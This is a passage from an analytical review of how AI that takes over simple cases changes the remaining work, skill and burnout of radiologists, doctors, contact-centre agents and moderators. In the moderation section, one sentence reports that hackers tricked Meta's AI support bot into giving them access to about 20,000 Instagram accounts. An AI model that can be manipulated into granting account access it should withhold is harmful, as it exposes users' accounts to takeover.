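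Schalekamp and colleagues warn that the real saving may be below 15%, because normal X-rays are quick to read. In the Korean data, with AI results hidden, an image the AI classified as normal took about 85% as long to read as the average image. The last two rows of the table apply that ratio to the Dutch figures to give an idea of how far below 15% the saving might be.

| | Cases removed | Reading time saved | Rise in mean time per remaining case |
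| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German mammograms, times as measured | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| German mammograms, adjusted for the tag | 57% | 48% | 20% |
| Korean X-rays, AI results hidden | 55% | 47% | 19% |
| Dutch X-rays, default threshold | 36% | 31% | 9% |
| Dutch X-rays, cautious threshold | 15% | 13% | 3% |

In medical imaging, then, the remaining cases take only moderately longer, even when the AI removes more than half of the work. The invented contact centre, where mean handling time rose by 40% after the chatbot took half of the contacts, had a more extreme mix of short and long cases than any of these hospitals. A hospital that chose the cautious threshold might not notice a change in how long its average case takes.

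### Readings and minutes in the Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest test of AI in breast screening because it assigned women at random. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the screen-reading workload by 44.3% in the trial's first analysis, of 80,033 women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to one reader instead of two. That is an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a fall of 45%, so the reported reduction is consistent with a count of readings rather than a measurement of time spent.

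The two would differ if high-risk mammograms took longer to read. If they took three times as long as the others, the trial's routing would save 37.5% of reading time, but the average reading would take 14% longer because high-risk examinations would make up 18% of all readings instead of 10%. This rise is smaller than in the German calculation because a person still reads every easy scan once.

In the later results, reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0) despite fewer readings. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, although chance could explain that difference.

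### How much of a radiologist's year this affects

Reading screening mammograms took up 9% of breast radiologists' working time in Norway in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). The study covered all 16 of the country's breast centres, where 95 radiologists fill about 71 full-time positions and reading took 6.5 full-time years of work. Replacing one of the two readers of each mammogram with AI would halve the reading time, freeing about 4.5% of radiologists' time, or about 8 working days a year for one full-time radiologist. The true saving may be lower, because Hovda and colleagues allowed a minute for each reading when the measured mean was 41 seconds.

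The rest of the screening work would stay. Consensus meetings took 2.9 full-time years, and examining the women who were called back took 6.2. These two tasks now make up about 59% of radiologists' screening time and would make up 74% if AI replaced one reader. A recall examination takes about an hour, with a patient who knows that her mammogram looked suspicious. Radiologists would therefore spend a smaller share of their screening time reading mammograms and a larger share with worried patients. The shift across their whole job would be much smaller, since more than three-quarters of their work is outside screening.

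More recalls could also cancel the saving, because one recall takes as long as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculate that an increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 full-time years of work, more than the 3.3 that AI would free. By their figures, a recall rate of about 4.9% would cancel the saving. Recall rates in the trials have been well below that. MASAI's first analysis found rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In Denmark, recalls fell by about a fifth after AI was introduced.

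### When online access adds to a family doctor's work

Breast screening has a fixed number of patients because the programme decides whom to invite, but a more convenient family doctor service may attract people who would otherwise not have asked for help. *The Impact of Digital-First Consultations on Workload in General Practice* (Salisbury, Murphy and Duncan, 2020) modelled how this affects the workload of general practitioners (GPs) in the UK. In a digital-first system, patients must start with an online form, a phone call or a video call, and see a doctor in person only if necessary.

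Using the best evidence then available, the model predicted that GPs would have 25% more work with online forms, 3% more with phone calls and 31% more with video. Online forms add work because a doctor spends about 4 minutes on each one and still has to phone or see 70% of the patients. The model also assumes that 10% of online requests are new demand. Rerunning it without that demand gives an increase of about 13.5%, so new demand accounts for nearly half of the extra work from online forms.

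If calls last 5 minutes and attract no new demand, they save work only if at least 55% of them settle the matter without an appointment. The published studies suggested that 52% do. Online forms save work only if about half of the requests end with the form and fewer than 4% are new demand, but British studies found that about 30% ended with the form.

A doctor read every form in this model, so there were no easy cases in the sense used here. If AI handled the forms without a doctor, closed the same 30% of requests and saved the doctor the 4 minutes on all of them, GPs' work would fall by 19% by the model's arithmetic, even with the new demand.

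But the model ignores the selection effect, because it assumes that a face-to-face consultation takes 9 minutes however many simple requests the system has already filtered out. If the consultations that followed an online request took 27% longer than the model assumes, the 19% saving would disappear. An increase of that size would not be extreme, since the mean reading time in the German data would rise by 20% to 31%.

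### What angry customers do to an agent's speed

A hard case in radiology is mainly one that takes longer to judge, but in a contact centre it may also be one with an angry customer. In *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (2021), Daniel Altman and colleagues measured how much time this anger adds. They used software to score the emotion in the text of 141,654 customer service chats. They compared replies within the same chat, where the customer's mood changes but the problem stays the same, so that difficult problems wouldn't distort the result.

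Altman (2021), in *Emotional Load in Service Systems*, the doctoral thesis that contains the study, reports that agents took about 20% longer to answer a negative message than a positive one. Most of that gap lies between positive and neutral messages. Agents answered positive messages about 15% faster than neutral ones, so they can have been only a few percent slower with negative ones. For an agent whose chatbot has taken the simple queries, losing the pleased customers could therefore cost more speed than gaining angry ones. (Some of this may be due to what positive messages contain, since a customer who writes to say that the fix worked hasn't asked for anything else.)

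Chats that began with a negative message also lasted about 3.5 exchanges longer than those with a neutral start, when the average chat had about 10. Because this compares different chats, it is harder to rule out that people with worse problems start out angrier. The result also depends on a statistical correction for errors in the emotion scores. A one-point drop in the first message's score adds 1.7 exchanges with the correction but 0.25 without it. The effect on reply speed is less sensitive to the correction but still falls by about half without it.

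In *Integrating Emotional Load into Service Operations*, Yom-Tov and Rafaeli (2022), two members of the same team, combine the effects into one comparison, in which a negative customer takes 15.7 minutes to handle and a positive one 7.6. Slower replies alone would lengthen 7.6 minutes only to about 9, so most of the difference must come from the extra exchanges, for which the evidence is less secure. If the figures are right, agents spend a third of their time on negative customers when one customer in five is negative and the rest are positive.

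Slow replies also made customers more negative, which in turn slowed the agents down. Doubling the reply time lowered the emotion score by about half a standard deviation in the analysis that controlled for message and chat length, but by much less in a simpler analysis. A manager who cuts staff in line with the number of contacts, without allowing for the longer ones that remain, could start this cycle even if the chatbot itself doesn't annoy customers.

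The study shows how much more time agents would need with a worse mix of customers. It does not measure the effect of AI, because it did not compare agents before and after a chatbot took their simple chats. Measuring time also leaves out some of the strain. In another part of the thesis, doctors and nurses rated aggression from the people they served as highly demanding emotionally and administrative work as undemanding, so replacing administrative work with aggressive encounters makes a shift harder even if its length stays the same.

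### Industry claims about handling time and resignations

If agents now get longer contacts and angrier customers, contact centres that use AI should have rising handling times and perhaps more resignations. Consultants and trade publications claim both, usually without giving supporting data.

*AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, by the contact-centre trade organisation ICMI, is typical. It claims that handling time is rising steadily wherever companies have successfully introduced AI, but names no company and gives no figures to support this. Its only numbers on workload are for a hypothetical team that gets 100,000 calls a month, averaging 6 minutes each, before AI takes 60% of them. ICMI concludes that the amount of work has not fallen. For that to be true, the remaining 40,000 calls would have to average 15 minutes instead of 6. At 12 minutes, the length ICMI gives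 for a complex call that an agent resolves fully, the team would have 20% less work than before.

The claims about resignations are weaker still. ICMI puts the industry's long-standing turnover at 30% to 45% a year and claims that agents are now leaving even faster. In *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout*, Pasto (2026), an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes the same range as common today and adds that replacing an agent costs more than $20,000. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) repeats the range for the United States, "from our read of industry data". None of the three discloses a dataset. If turnover was in this range before AI and still is, the figures don't show an increase.

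Customer Experience Dive reports a finding by the research firm Gartner that 60% of employees do not want to take on more complex tasks, but does not give the sample size, the question or the date. A contact-centre specialist at the consultancy Deloitte told the same publication that some clients' agents get "edge case after edge case after edge case", but described these as extreme examples. Gartner also reports that agents are more likely to want to leave when their software gives them a lot of guidance and little context. Software may therefore be another reason for resignations at companies that adopt AI, since they often introduce new software for agents while a chatbot is taking over the simple calls.

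These firms talk to many contact centres and may well be right about the direction of the change, but they also sell advice on how to deal with it. As with abuse rates, a contact centre could test the claim by comparing contacts of one type before and after the chatbot was introduced. If billing disputes take longer than they did before, the selection effect can't be the whole explanation.

### Fewer agents in most places

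Better data exist on employment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. From 2009 until two years ago, it had never fallen year on year, but it has now fallen for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in high-income countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT, but has since stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing.

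In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by about 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures in Contact Center Pipeline, which estimates that the true fall is nearer 10%. In the Philippines, by contrast, outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). One possible reason, which the economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune, is that AI makes it easier to trade work across languages, so some jobs may have moved between countries instead of disappearing.

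A fall in headcount does not show whether the remaining workers have more to do. If agents' total work had fallen by 30%, as in the worked example, and staff by only 5%, each agent would have much less to do. If the work had fallen by only 2%, each would have more. Revelio Labs counts workers but not contacts, so its figures are consistent with either case.

Wages give an indirect hint about what kind of work remains. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that when automation takes the simple tasks and leaves the expert ones, pay rises as employment falls. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that growth in customer service salaries has stagnated since May 2025 and that job postings are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, citing the job site Indeed only for the postings figure. Falling demand without rising pay would make sense if employers don't regard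 the remaining work as more expert, however tiring it is. It could also mean that laid-off agents are competing for the remaining jobs, or that wages adjust slowly.

Most call-centre workers who change jobs do not move up. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Agents who find the new case mix exhausting may therefore have few attractive alternatives, so a contact centre could have low turnover even if its staff are unhappy.

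### What platforms disclose about moderation

Content moderation has the least informative figures of the three fields. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report from June that AI handled 50% of Meta's content review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of 2026. (The headline refers to staff, but the percentages describe tasks.)

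People's share of tasks would drop from a half to a tenth, so if the total number of tasks stays the same, they would review a fifth as many items as in June. If those items took twice as long as the ones people reviewed in June, their working hours would fall by only 60%. If Meta then cut its reviewers by 80%, each remaining reviewer would have twice as much work. Meta employees have told reporters that some teams have already shrunk by a third or more, but without handling times it is impossible to tell whether their work shrank too.

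The percentages also leave out work that AI creates. Hutchinson reports that hackers had recently tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Each request looked finished when the bot granted it, but may have later created a much harder task for a person.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, how the platform uses automation, and how often that automation makes mistakes. Platforms must also send the European Commission a record of each decision to restrict content, stating whether software made the decision. Researchers can use this data to see whether a platform is cutting moderators in one language while making more automated decisions.

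None of these figures measures the difficulty of what moderators see. A moderator who spends a day on spam and one who spends it on videos of abuse each count as one person, and a removal that took two seconds counts the same as one that took ten minutes. Meta could provide a measure of difficulty, because its software already ranks posts by likely harm before people review them. If it published how many posts of each rank an average reviewer sees in a shift, and how long each post takes to review, outsiders could check whether each hour of review got harder as the AI's share rose from 50% towards 90%.

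## Before-and-after studies of skill

Time per case is a poor measure of whether workers are getting better or worse at their jobs. AI could cause deskilling, either because experienced staff lose ability or because newcomers fail to learn, but it could also make people better at hard cases by giving them more practice. Most of the evidence concerns lost ability, and the most widely discussed study is of colonoscopy.

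### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is the adenoma detection rate, and a higher rate goes with better cancer prevention. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish clinics before and after they introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Because of a trial, it ran only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to the software worked without it.

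The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this 6.0-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

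The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and found cancer in 8 patients, compared with 6 earlier. So they may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are rare, and the study could have failed to detect a change.

This AI helped with every examination on the days it ran and handled none on its own, so it did not leave the doctors with harder cases. The study is about reliance on AI, and its findings are more relevant to a radiologist who reads scans marked by an AI than to a support agent whose chatbot handles password resets.

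Forgetting seems an unlikely cause of such a quick change, since someone with decades of experience would hardly forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. The data contain only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, though the doctors also used the AI in its first weeks and in screening. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they had to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If this happened in Poland, the doctors had lost a habit of searching and might recover it quickly.

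### Whether the patients had changed

The most serious objection is that the patients in the two periods may have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as good. The researchers could not fully adjust for this because they did not know why 37% of the patients had come. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation and longer trends could also have contributed.

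The results with AI strengthen this doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. The same software had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so the rate with AI should have been about 34% if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, 25.3% with AI would correspond to about 21% without it. That is close to the 22.4% the doctors achieved without AI, so a change in patients could explain the whole result.

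Budzyń and colleagues interpret the gap differently. They argue that doctors in the trials may have done worse without AI because they had grown used to it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. If so, the 20% and 34% figures are both too high. The Polish data don't show which interpretation is right.

The fall was also uneven. The rate fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and by 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. Among the five female doctors it dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Some of the best performers may have had a lucky first period, which would explain why their rates fell furthest but would not by itself explain why the rate fell at all four clinics.

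In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors who work with AI *reallocate* their skill, in that they get less practice at spotting growths but pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The researchers thought this need not do harm as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study offers little support for reallocation. It did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and better exposure should have helped them find more adenomas.

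In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov brought up sessile serrated lesions, a kind of growth that the detection rate leaves out. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss could be greater for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for clinical trials to determine whether the effect was real.

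### A follow-up in Norway

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a larger one that found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

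| Share of examinations with a finding | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

In Norway, after the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. The Norwegian results therefore make a lasting loss of that size unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

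Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using it. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the software, since it had not helped them find more polyps and some found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones an inattentive doctor misses.

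A third study makes it less likely that switching between AI and no AI is enough to cause a loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors who did colonoscopies both with and without AI over three years, and the doctors' detection without AI did not decline. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance when the AI was off, which suggests they may have learned from it. The reply still advises caution, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

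Neither later study reproduced the decline seen in the Polish study, so that decline is weak evidence that AI erodes the ability of experienced doctors. It is still a good reason to measure how well people work without AI, because a hospital that tracked only AI-assisted results would not notice if their unassisted work got worse.

### What pilots and accountants forget

Aviation has a longer history of automation, and pilots' skills do not all seem to fade equally. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They recorded how often the pilots made a significant error, which, according to Flight Safety Foundation, meant straying too far from the right speed, altitude or course.

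Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that pilots remained good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They did worse at some mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these mental skills only if they stay actively involved in supervising the automation, according to Inside Science. Bainbridge had feared that operators who only watch a process would lose such skills.

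The finding about hand control is less secure. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand and concluded that automation does erode fine motor skills. Casner and colleagues had a much smaller sample and relied on pilots' own reports of how much they practised. They also did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so some of the differences could have existed before then.

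If mental skills fade first, an agent whose chatbot handles password resets would probably still be good at talking to customers but might forget the steps of a reset. A 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), found something similar and may be the closest match to AI closing the easy cases. The accountants had used an automated system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Losing these skills may not matter while the software works, but it leaves a company with nobody to take over when the software fails or to notice when it does a routine task wrongly.

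### Emergency doctors who choose easy patients

People who lose their easy cases may still gain from working on harder ones. The best evidence on this comes from hospital emergency departments, where doctors can often choose their next patient. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, analysed more than 90,000 visits to one American hospital over two years. For every additional patient a doctor was already treating, the odds that the doctor would choose an easy patient next rose by 18%. ("Easy" here means that a nurse had judged the patient's condition less severe.)

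Choosing easy patients when busy helped doctors in the short run. By the study's estimates, a doctor with an average load of about four patients could discharge an easy patient in roughly half the time a harder one took. But the doctors most inclined to choose this way took 5.6% longer per patient after adjustment for difficulty, or about 11 minutes more on an average visit of 3.2 hours.

The published version of *Task Selection and Workload* (2020) used six years of data and reported less favorable results even for the short run. Choosing easy patients seemed to increase the number treated per shift, but after adjusting for patient complexity, it was associated with lower output. Doctors who did more easy work and less hard work also gained less speed over time.

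If easy patients teach doctors little, an AI that takes those patients should leave doctors with more instructive work. But the slower doctors may have chosen easy patients because they already struggled with hard ones, in which case choosing easy patients did not make them slow. The doctors in the study also still saw a mix of easy and hard patients, and hard cases might teach less when they come one after another and doctors have no time to think about what went wrong.

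Easy patients may also have helped the doctors cope. Doctors who turned to them under pressure had steadier treatment times, and they would lose that option if AI took the easy cases. The published version attributes the behaviour to fatigue and the sense of progress from finishing something, but this explanation comes from a laboratory study that deserves little weight. Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, was responsible for collecting and analysing the study's data. After other researchers challenged the data in several of Gino's papers, her co-authors set out where the data in their joint work had come from. According to Many Co-Authors' *Task Selection And Workload*, the other three never had access to the raw laboratory data. Gino had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data, so the main findings do not depend on the laboratory study.

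Studies of trainees give more direct evidence that practice on hard cases helps. Chu (2024), in *Essays in Hospital Organization, Infrastructure, and Productivity*, studied doctors in a four-year emergency medicine programme at the University of California, San Francisco. By the end of the programme, complex patients (those whom a statistical model predicted would need admission to the hospital) spent 10.3% less time in the department under a trainee's care. There was no such gain for simple patients. However, the trainees' patients were no less likely to return within 14 days.

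These results are encouraging for people who already have the basic skills. They don't show that everyone benefits from harder work, and in the telemarketing experiment described earlier, the less skilled agents felt demoralised by it.

### Whether newcomers need easy cases

Chu concludes that trainees learn relatively little from simple patients, which suggests that AI could take those patients without much harm to training. But this assumes that treating simple patients does not prepare a doctor for complex ones, which Chu did not test. The trainees had also finished medical school, so they may have learned the basics before the study began. They improved most in the number of patients they could handle in an eight-hour shift, which rose from three to almost eight as they learned to manage more at once. Simple patients could be useful practice for managing several patients at once.

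Easy cases probably matter more in radiology. A trainee has to learn how much healthy tissue varies to recognise what is abnormal, and much of that learning comes from clearly normal scans. A trainee who saw only the scans that an AI flagged as doubtful might get a distorted idea of how healthy tissue looks. The emergency department results can't show whether this would happen, because they measure speed in a different kind of work.

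Training on hard cases alone would also produce only small gains in speed relative to the delays it causes. Chu estimates that the hospital must accept a 1% longer stay for complex patients to make a trainee 0.053% faster in the future. If AI takes the simple patients, novices will learn more often on the patients for whom delays and mistakes matter most. In a contact centre, a new agent's first caller might be disputing a fraudulent payment and have already argued with a chatbot.

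Other studies have looked at newcomers who learn with AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the AI but did not keep the gain. Their rate was 31.9% originally and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis took account of which doctor did each examination, because doctors who had found more polyps from the start did most of the examinations in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures in the later work of doctors trained with AI than in that of doctors trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

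In a less encouraging experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant, according to Scientific American. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The quiz measured only what people had learned from one task, so it can't show whether the assisted group would have caught up with more practice.

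In all three studies, the newcomers still worked on every case, with the AI's help. A trainee who never sees the easy cases might learn less than they did, because those cases give the trainee nothing to observe. Or the trainee might learn more, because the AI does not supply answers to the remaining cases.

### What hiring data can show

Hiring figures are easier to collect than test results, but they are not evidence on training. If junior workers in occupations exposed to AI continue to fare worse than senior ones, fewer people will learn these jobs, and experienced staff may be in short supply later.

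Hiring data can't show whether new hires learn less. One contact centre might hire half as many new agents but give each plenty of simple contacts to practise on. Another might hire as many as ever while its chatbot takes all the simple contacts. The first would look worse in employment statistics, but new agents at the second would be more likely to miss out on training. Companies also hire fewer juniors when demand falls or they move work abroad. In Ide's model, training gets worse without any fall in the number of entry-level jobs.

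A contact centre could measure lost learning more directly by giving the same set of disputes to agents with six months' experience, some hired before the chatbot arrived and some after. Agents from the two periods might differ in ability, so a better test would be to send simple contacts to a random half of new agents and compare the two halves on hard cases a year later.

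## Surveys of burnout and working conditions

A skill test can't measure exhaustion, so most evidence on burnout comes from questionnaires, which rarely ask how a worker's case mix has changed.

### Abuse and stress before chatbots were common

Customer abuse and agent stress were already linked when most contact centres relied on people. Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) analysed 2,100 responses to a December 2017 survey of US call-centre workers in the Communications Workers of America, the union for which they wrote the report, *Making Call Center Jobs Better*. More than half of the respondents felt burned out by their work every day. Among agents with very high personal stress, 73% often or frequently experienced customer abuse, compared with 27% of those with low stress.

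Some of the anger came from earlier steps in the process. Around 80% of agents said customers often blamed them for things beyond their control and were frustrated at being transferred. An agent who takes over from a failed chatbot today is in much the same position.

Only about 5% of the union's members at these companies responded. Stressed agents may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is a poor measure of how common burnout was. Comparing high-stress and low-stress agents is more reliable, but it doesn't show that abuse caused the stress. Stressed agents may provoke customers or remember bad calls better.

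The older research that Doellgast and O'Brady review suggests that agents could be both harmed and helped when AI takes the easy calls. In a 2002 study by Deery and colleagues, agents who felt they lacked the skills for the job were more emotionally exhausted, and agents left with only disputes might feel that way. Agents who found their work repetitive were also more exhausted, so handing over repetitive calls such as password resets might help.

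### Long calls, short calls and two calmer companies

In the 2017 survey, agents who handled longer calls and more types of calls reported more stress and less job satisfaction. The number of calls they took per day made no clear difference. This fits the idea that difficult calls tire people more than a high number of calls does. Among agents with very high stress, 59% said that at least a few times a week they got calls their training had not prepared them for, compared with 36% of those with low stress.

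Differences between companies also initially suggest that shorter calls go with lower stress. At the two companies with the largest share of calls under 10 minutes, about a third of agents reported very high stress, compared with more than 60% at most of the others. Agents at one of the two, which the report calls Company 1, took 58 calls a day, compared with a survey average of 33.

But Company 1 also differed from the rest in almost every other way. 12% of its agents said someone listened to their calls at least once a week to evaluate them, compared with 40% overall, and 19% thought outsourcing was likely to lead to layoffs, compared with 75% overall. Its agents may have been calmer because their calls were short, because managers monitored them less, or because they expected to keep their jobs.

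Company 4, the other calm company, weakens monitoring as an explanation. Its agents were more likely than average to have managers capture their screens and track their text messages. They also got the least training, and most of them feared outsourcing. But at both calm companies, only about 30% of agents were eligible for performance-based pay, compared with at least 66% at every other company. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of short calls from the effect of pay.

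### Call length and unfair targets

*Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) analysed 1,894 of the same responses, all from telecommunications companies, using a statistical model that included several causes together. It measured emotional exhaustion with six questions and used call length as a stand-in for the complexity of the work.

Agents who agreed that performance targets were reasonable tended to be less exhausted (r = −0.41), as did those who agreed that managers used monitoring to develop agents' skills (r = −0.33). The correlation between exhaustion and call length was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Based on the squared correlations, views of targets could account for 17% of the variation in exhaustion by themselves, views of monitoring for 11%, and call length for less than half a percent. The links with targets and monitoring remained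 after adjusting for call length, age, education and employer.

This is the best evidence in these surveys that management matters more than the difficulty of the calls, but the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. Exhausted people tend to judge everything at work more harshly, so their opinion of the targets may partly reflect their exhaustion. Call length is more objective, so mood affects it less. It is also a crude measure of difficulty, because slow software, which 86% of agents reported, can prolong a simple call.

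Harder calls may also harm agents by making their targets harder to meet. Agents with longer calls were somewhat less likely to find their targets reasonable (a correlation of −0.12). In the invented contact centre described earlier, the chatbot raised mean handling time from 7.2 to 10.1 minutes. An agent with an eight-minute target would have met it before and missed it afterwards, without working more slowly on any contact. In a survey, the agent would then report exhaustion and unfair targets, and a statistical model could attribute the whole effect to management even though it began with the case mix.

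Other targets could work the same way. Union representatives told O'Brady and Doellgast that one company counted it against agents when a customer called back within 30 days, even about something else. Alibaba's customers returned more often after an emotional escalation, so a target like this would penalise the agents who took the angriest customers.

### AI that answers customers and AI that watches agents

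Agents with more *discretion*, researchers' term for the freedom to make their own decisions, also reported less stress in the 2017 survey. Among agents with very high stress, 38% had little or no say in decisions such as adjusting a price or issuing a credit, compared with 20% of those with low stress. An agent who has no power to settle a hard dispute can only apologise, so discretion may matter more as AI takes over the simple contacts.

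AI can reduce workers' discretion while making their cases harder. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady et al., 2023) describes a wave of new tools that includes chatbots and voicebots for customers and closer remote monitoring, coaching and scheduling of agents. The CWA surveyed nearly 3,000 call-centre members with Cornell and McMaster universities in 2023, and majorities reported a wide variety of AI tools in their workplaces, according to a statement by the union's Ameenah Salaam, who argues that such tools increase stress. But if an employer introduces a chatbot and automated call scoring together, agents' stress levels alone can't show which is responsible.

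Working conditions also depend on how employers use the tools. In interviews reported in Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, call-centre workers who could overrule the AI's recommendations felt more autonomy than those who could not, although both groups had seen it make mistakes. Some employers used AI scores of agents' calls only for coaching, while others used them directly in performance evaluations, where a score could look arbitrary without context.

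### More complaints in South Korean call centres

Between September and November 2025, the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions asked 168 call-centre workers in South Korea more directly what changed when AI arrived. According to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, they reported an average of 8.55 customer complaints a day before their workplace introduced AI and 10.08 afterwards, an increase of 18%. Of those surveyed, 63.1% had dealt with complaints caused by the AI, mostly from irritated or angry customers, and 60.8% said their working conditions had got worse. Only 1.5% said management had consulted workers about the change.

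The sample included call centres without AI, whose staff could not have answered some of these questions. The figures of 60.8% and 1.5% can't come from 168 equally weighted answers, but they match 79 and 2 people out of 130, which may be the number who worked with AI. Even if those 130 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 60.8% would be about 8 percentage points.

The workers surveyed probably weren't a random sample, because a union federation can most easily reach its own members and people with grievances. They also had to remember how many complaints they used to get, perhaps years earlier. The average rose by about one and a half complaints a day, and someone who now dislikes the AI could easily misremember by that much.

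If the increase is accurate, selection is probably not the only cause, because in the invented contact centre it could add at most 9% to the abusive contacts in a shift. Customers gave similar reports in a separate survey by the same institute. Of 706 people who had used AI systems at call centres, 54.2% were dissatisfied and 18% satisfied, and 43.8% complained that their enquiry took longer. But complaints fell at the telecoms company that replaced its phone menu with voice AI, according to company records.

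The sponsor, a union federation, has an interest in the result because it can use evidence of worse conditions in negotiations. Companies that sell software have an interest in favorable results. In one such company's survey, reported by Allwork.Space (2025), 94% of frontline workers who used AI said it made their jobs easier, and 40% reported less stress and burnout. Many frontline workers use AI to arrange shifts or handle repetitive tasks, which needn't leave them with angrier customers. The two surveys may therefore disagree partly because they asked about different kinds of AI. Neither gave the same people a standard burnout questionnaire before and after AI was introduced.

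### Burnout among Chinese radiologists

The largest survey to use a standard questionnaire is *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024). It covered 6,726 hospital radiologists across mainland China between May and October 2023, and 89% of those invited took part. It compared radiologists who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images with those who seldom or never did. Radiologists counted as burned out if they scored high enough on either emotional exhaustion or detachment.

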